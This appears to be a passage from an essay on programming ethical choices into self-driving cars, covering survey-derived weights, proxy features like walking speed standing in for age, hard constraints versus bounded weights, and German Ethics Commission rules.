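The objection is strong against weights on age, gender or status, but much weaker against weights on injury severity or on animals, which don't rank one person above another. The Convention binds states, so it applies most directly to a government that approves or requires such cars. Two people don't have even chances of survival if the car is already heading for one of them, so the critics' supporting argument that a program favouring one group replaces an even chance with none is weak.

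Awad and colleagues meant their data to inform policymakers. Before critics accused them of wanting governments to adopt the results unchanged, they had already written that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". This answers that charge, but it does not help an engineer who copies weights from the data into a car.

### Deleting a weight or refitting the model

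If the law forbids a weight on age, an engineer could either set that weight to zero or remove age from the data and refit the model. These two methods can lead to opposite decisions.

Suppose, with invented figures, that every dilemma in a survey pairs a slow walker with a fast one. In 80% of the dilemmas, the slow walker is old and the fast one is young. In the other 20%, both are the same age. Respondents spare the slow walker in 27% of the mixed-age dilemmas and 62% of the same-age ones. A logistic model then gives:

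weight on slow = 0.5 (from the 62%)

weight on slow + weight on old = −1.0 (from the 27%)

weight on old = −1.5

If the engineer sets the weight on age to zero, the slow walker keeps an advantage of 0.5, and the car spares the slow walker in every dilemma.

A model fitted without age has only the overall share of slow walkers whom respondents spared:

(0.8 × 27%) + (0.2 × 62%) = 34%

This corresponds to a weight of −0.66 on walking slowly, so the car always hits the slow walker. In the mixed-age dilemmas, it hits the old person, as the original model did, even though the software no longer uses age. Walking speed has become a proxy, a feature that carries the effect of another. The car now also hits the slow walker when both people are young. That person might have an injured leg, and most respondents would have spared them. Height could also act as a proxy for age, since children are short.

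The same thing happens if researchers never record age. To keep age out of the car's decisions, they have to include it in the survey, estimate its weight together with the weights of related features, and then delete the weight for age.

Even with the weight set to zero, the remaining advantage for slow walkers favours old people on average, and walking speed may itself count as physical constitution under rule 9. If the engineer deletes the walking-speed weight too, the two people tie and the car needs an impartial rule to choose between them. The car may still use walking speed to predict who is in danger. If a slow walker has a 0.6 probability of being hit on one path and a fast walker 0.4 on the other, a car that gives both equal weight will protect the slow walker.

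Refitting the model without a feature can change the other weights, even if they are unrelated to that feature. Suppose one extra life has a weight of 1, and age adds 2 to the larger group's advantage in half of the dilemmas and subtracts 2 in the other half. Respondents save the larger group in 95% of the first kind and 27% of the second, or 61% overall. Without age, the model estimates the weight of an extra life at 0.45 instead of 1, although respondents value an extra life the same as before. If the other weights do not shrink by the same factor, the car's trade-offs between the remaining features also change.

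A regulator could run a simulated crash twice, changing only the person's recorded age. If the decision changes, the software uses age. But the refitted model in the example would pass this test because age is not one of its inputs, so the regulator would also have to simulate many crashes in which old and young people walk at realistic speeds, and compare how often the car hits each group. A difference would show where to look for a proxy, but it would not prove that the car discriminates, since old people may be harder to avoid.

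### Constraints, deletions and bounds

Deleting a feature's weight works when the feature must never count, but a rule like "people before animals" requires the car to consider both. Such a rule can instead be a hard constraint, which discards forbidden options before the car applies any weights, much as the goal function by Gros and colleagues compares harm groups first. It can also be a bounded weight, which is fitted to people's choices only within set limits.

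In the earlier choice between killing a dog and taking a small risk of injuring a person, suppose a survey suggests that an injury is 50 times as bad as the dog's death, but the regulator sets a minimum of 1,000 times. These figures are invented.

| Design | Risk to the person: 1% | Risk to the person: 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| Survey weight of 50 | Endangers the person | Endangers the person |
| Hard constraint | Kills the dog | Kills the dog |
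| Minimum weight of 1,000 | Kills the dog | Endangers the person |

The hard constraint follows rule 7 most literally, but under it the vehicle kills the dog to avoid a risk of one in 100,000. The bounded weight allows a risk to the person of up to 0.1%. It is unclear whether rule 7 permits any such risk, because it refers to preventing injury and does not mention probabilities.

Bounds can fail when many small harms add up. If an injury counts as much as one million euros of property damage, the car will injure someone to avoid two million euros of damage, which breaks rule 7. A hard constraint prevents this, but it can also lead to injuries when damage to property endangers people. The Ethics Commission gives the examples of an oil spill from a road tanker and a power failure across a large city. The Commission kept the simple rule because cars could not yet assess such consequences.

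Bounding the age weight is also the wrong approach, because even a weight of 0.01 determines who is hit whenever an old and a young person face equal risks.

A designer can combine the three methods by deleting personal features, applying hard constraints to substantial risks, and bounding the weights that remain. Someone must still set the threshold for a substantial risk. People's answers could inform it, but the regulator would have to justify it, because a high threshold could mean the constraint almost never applies.

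### What is left to measure

Once the filter has removed personal features and put people before animals and property, the most important open question is how to compare injuries of different severity. The Ethics Commission describes programming that would accept injuries to prevent deaths and keep the number of victims low. These priorities do not determine whether one severe injury is worse than three minor ones. Surveys could supply a ratio between severe and minor injuries, at least for choices among people already in danger.

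Human judgments can also inform the weights for animals and property. If no person is at risk, the Commission would put protecting highly developed animals ahead of avoiding simple property damage. People could help decide which animals this covers and how much risk of damage a car should accept to save one. These weights raise few human rights problems if the car first checks that nobody could be hurt.

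Under Germany's 2021 bill, a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law must bring itself to a safe state. It can then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who decides whether to allow it. Bonnefon and colleagues on the European expert group are more flexible. They would consider letting a car mount a kerb to make way for an emergency vehicle, for example, if the car can explain the decision and a court can review it. They reject comfort and efficiency as reasons for breaking a rule. A designer following their approach would need to know how large a safety gain justifies each infraction, and the estimates by Gros and colleagues are too uncertain to determine this.

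The expert group also invites research on whether the public would accept extra protection for vulnerable road users. Researchers could ask people how much more slowly they would be willing to travel to reduce the risk to cyclists. The question concerns everyday driving, and respondents wouldn't have to rank victims.

Neither the Moral Machine nor the experiment by Gros and colleagues varied both the severity of injuries and the number of victims. A new survey would have to vary both, as well as who was already in danger. It should also record age and other forbidden features so that researchers can separate their effects before deleting them.
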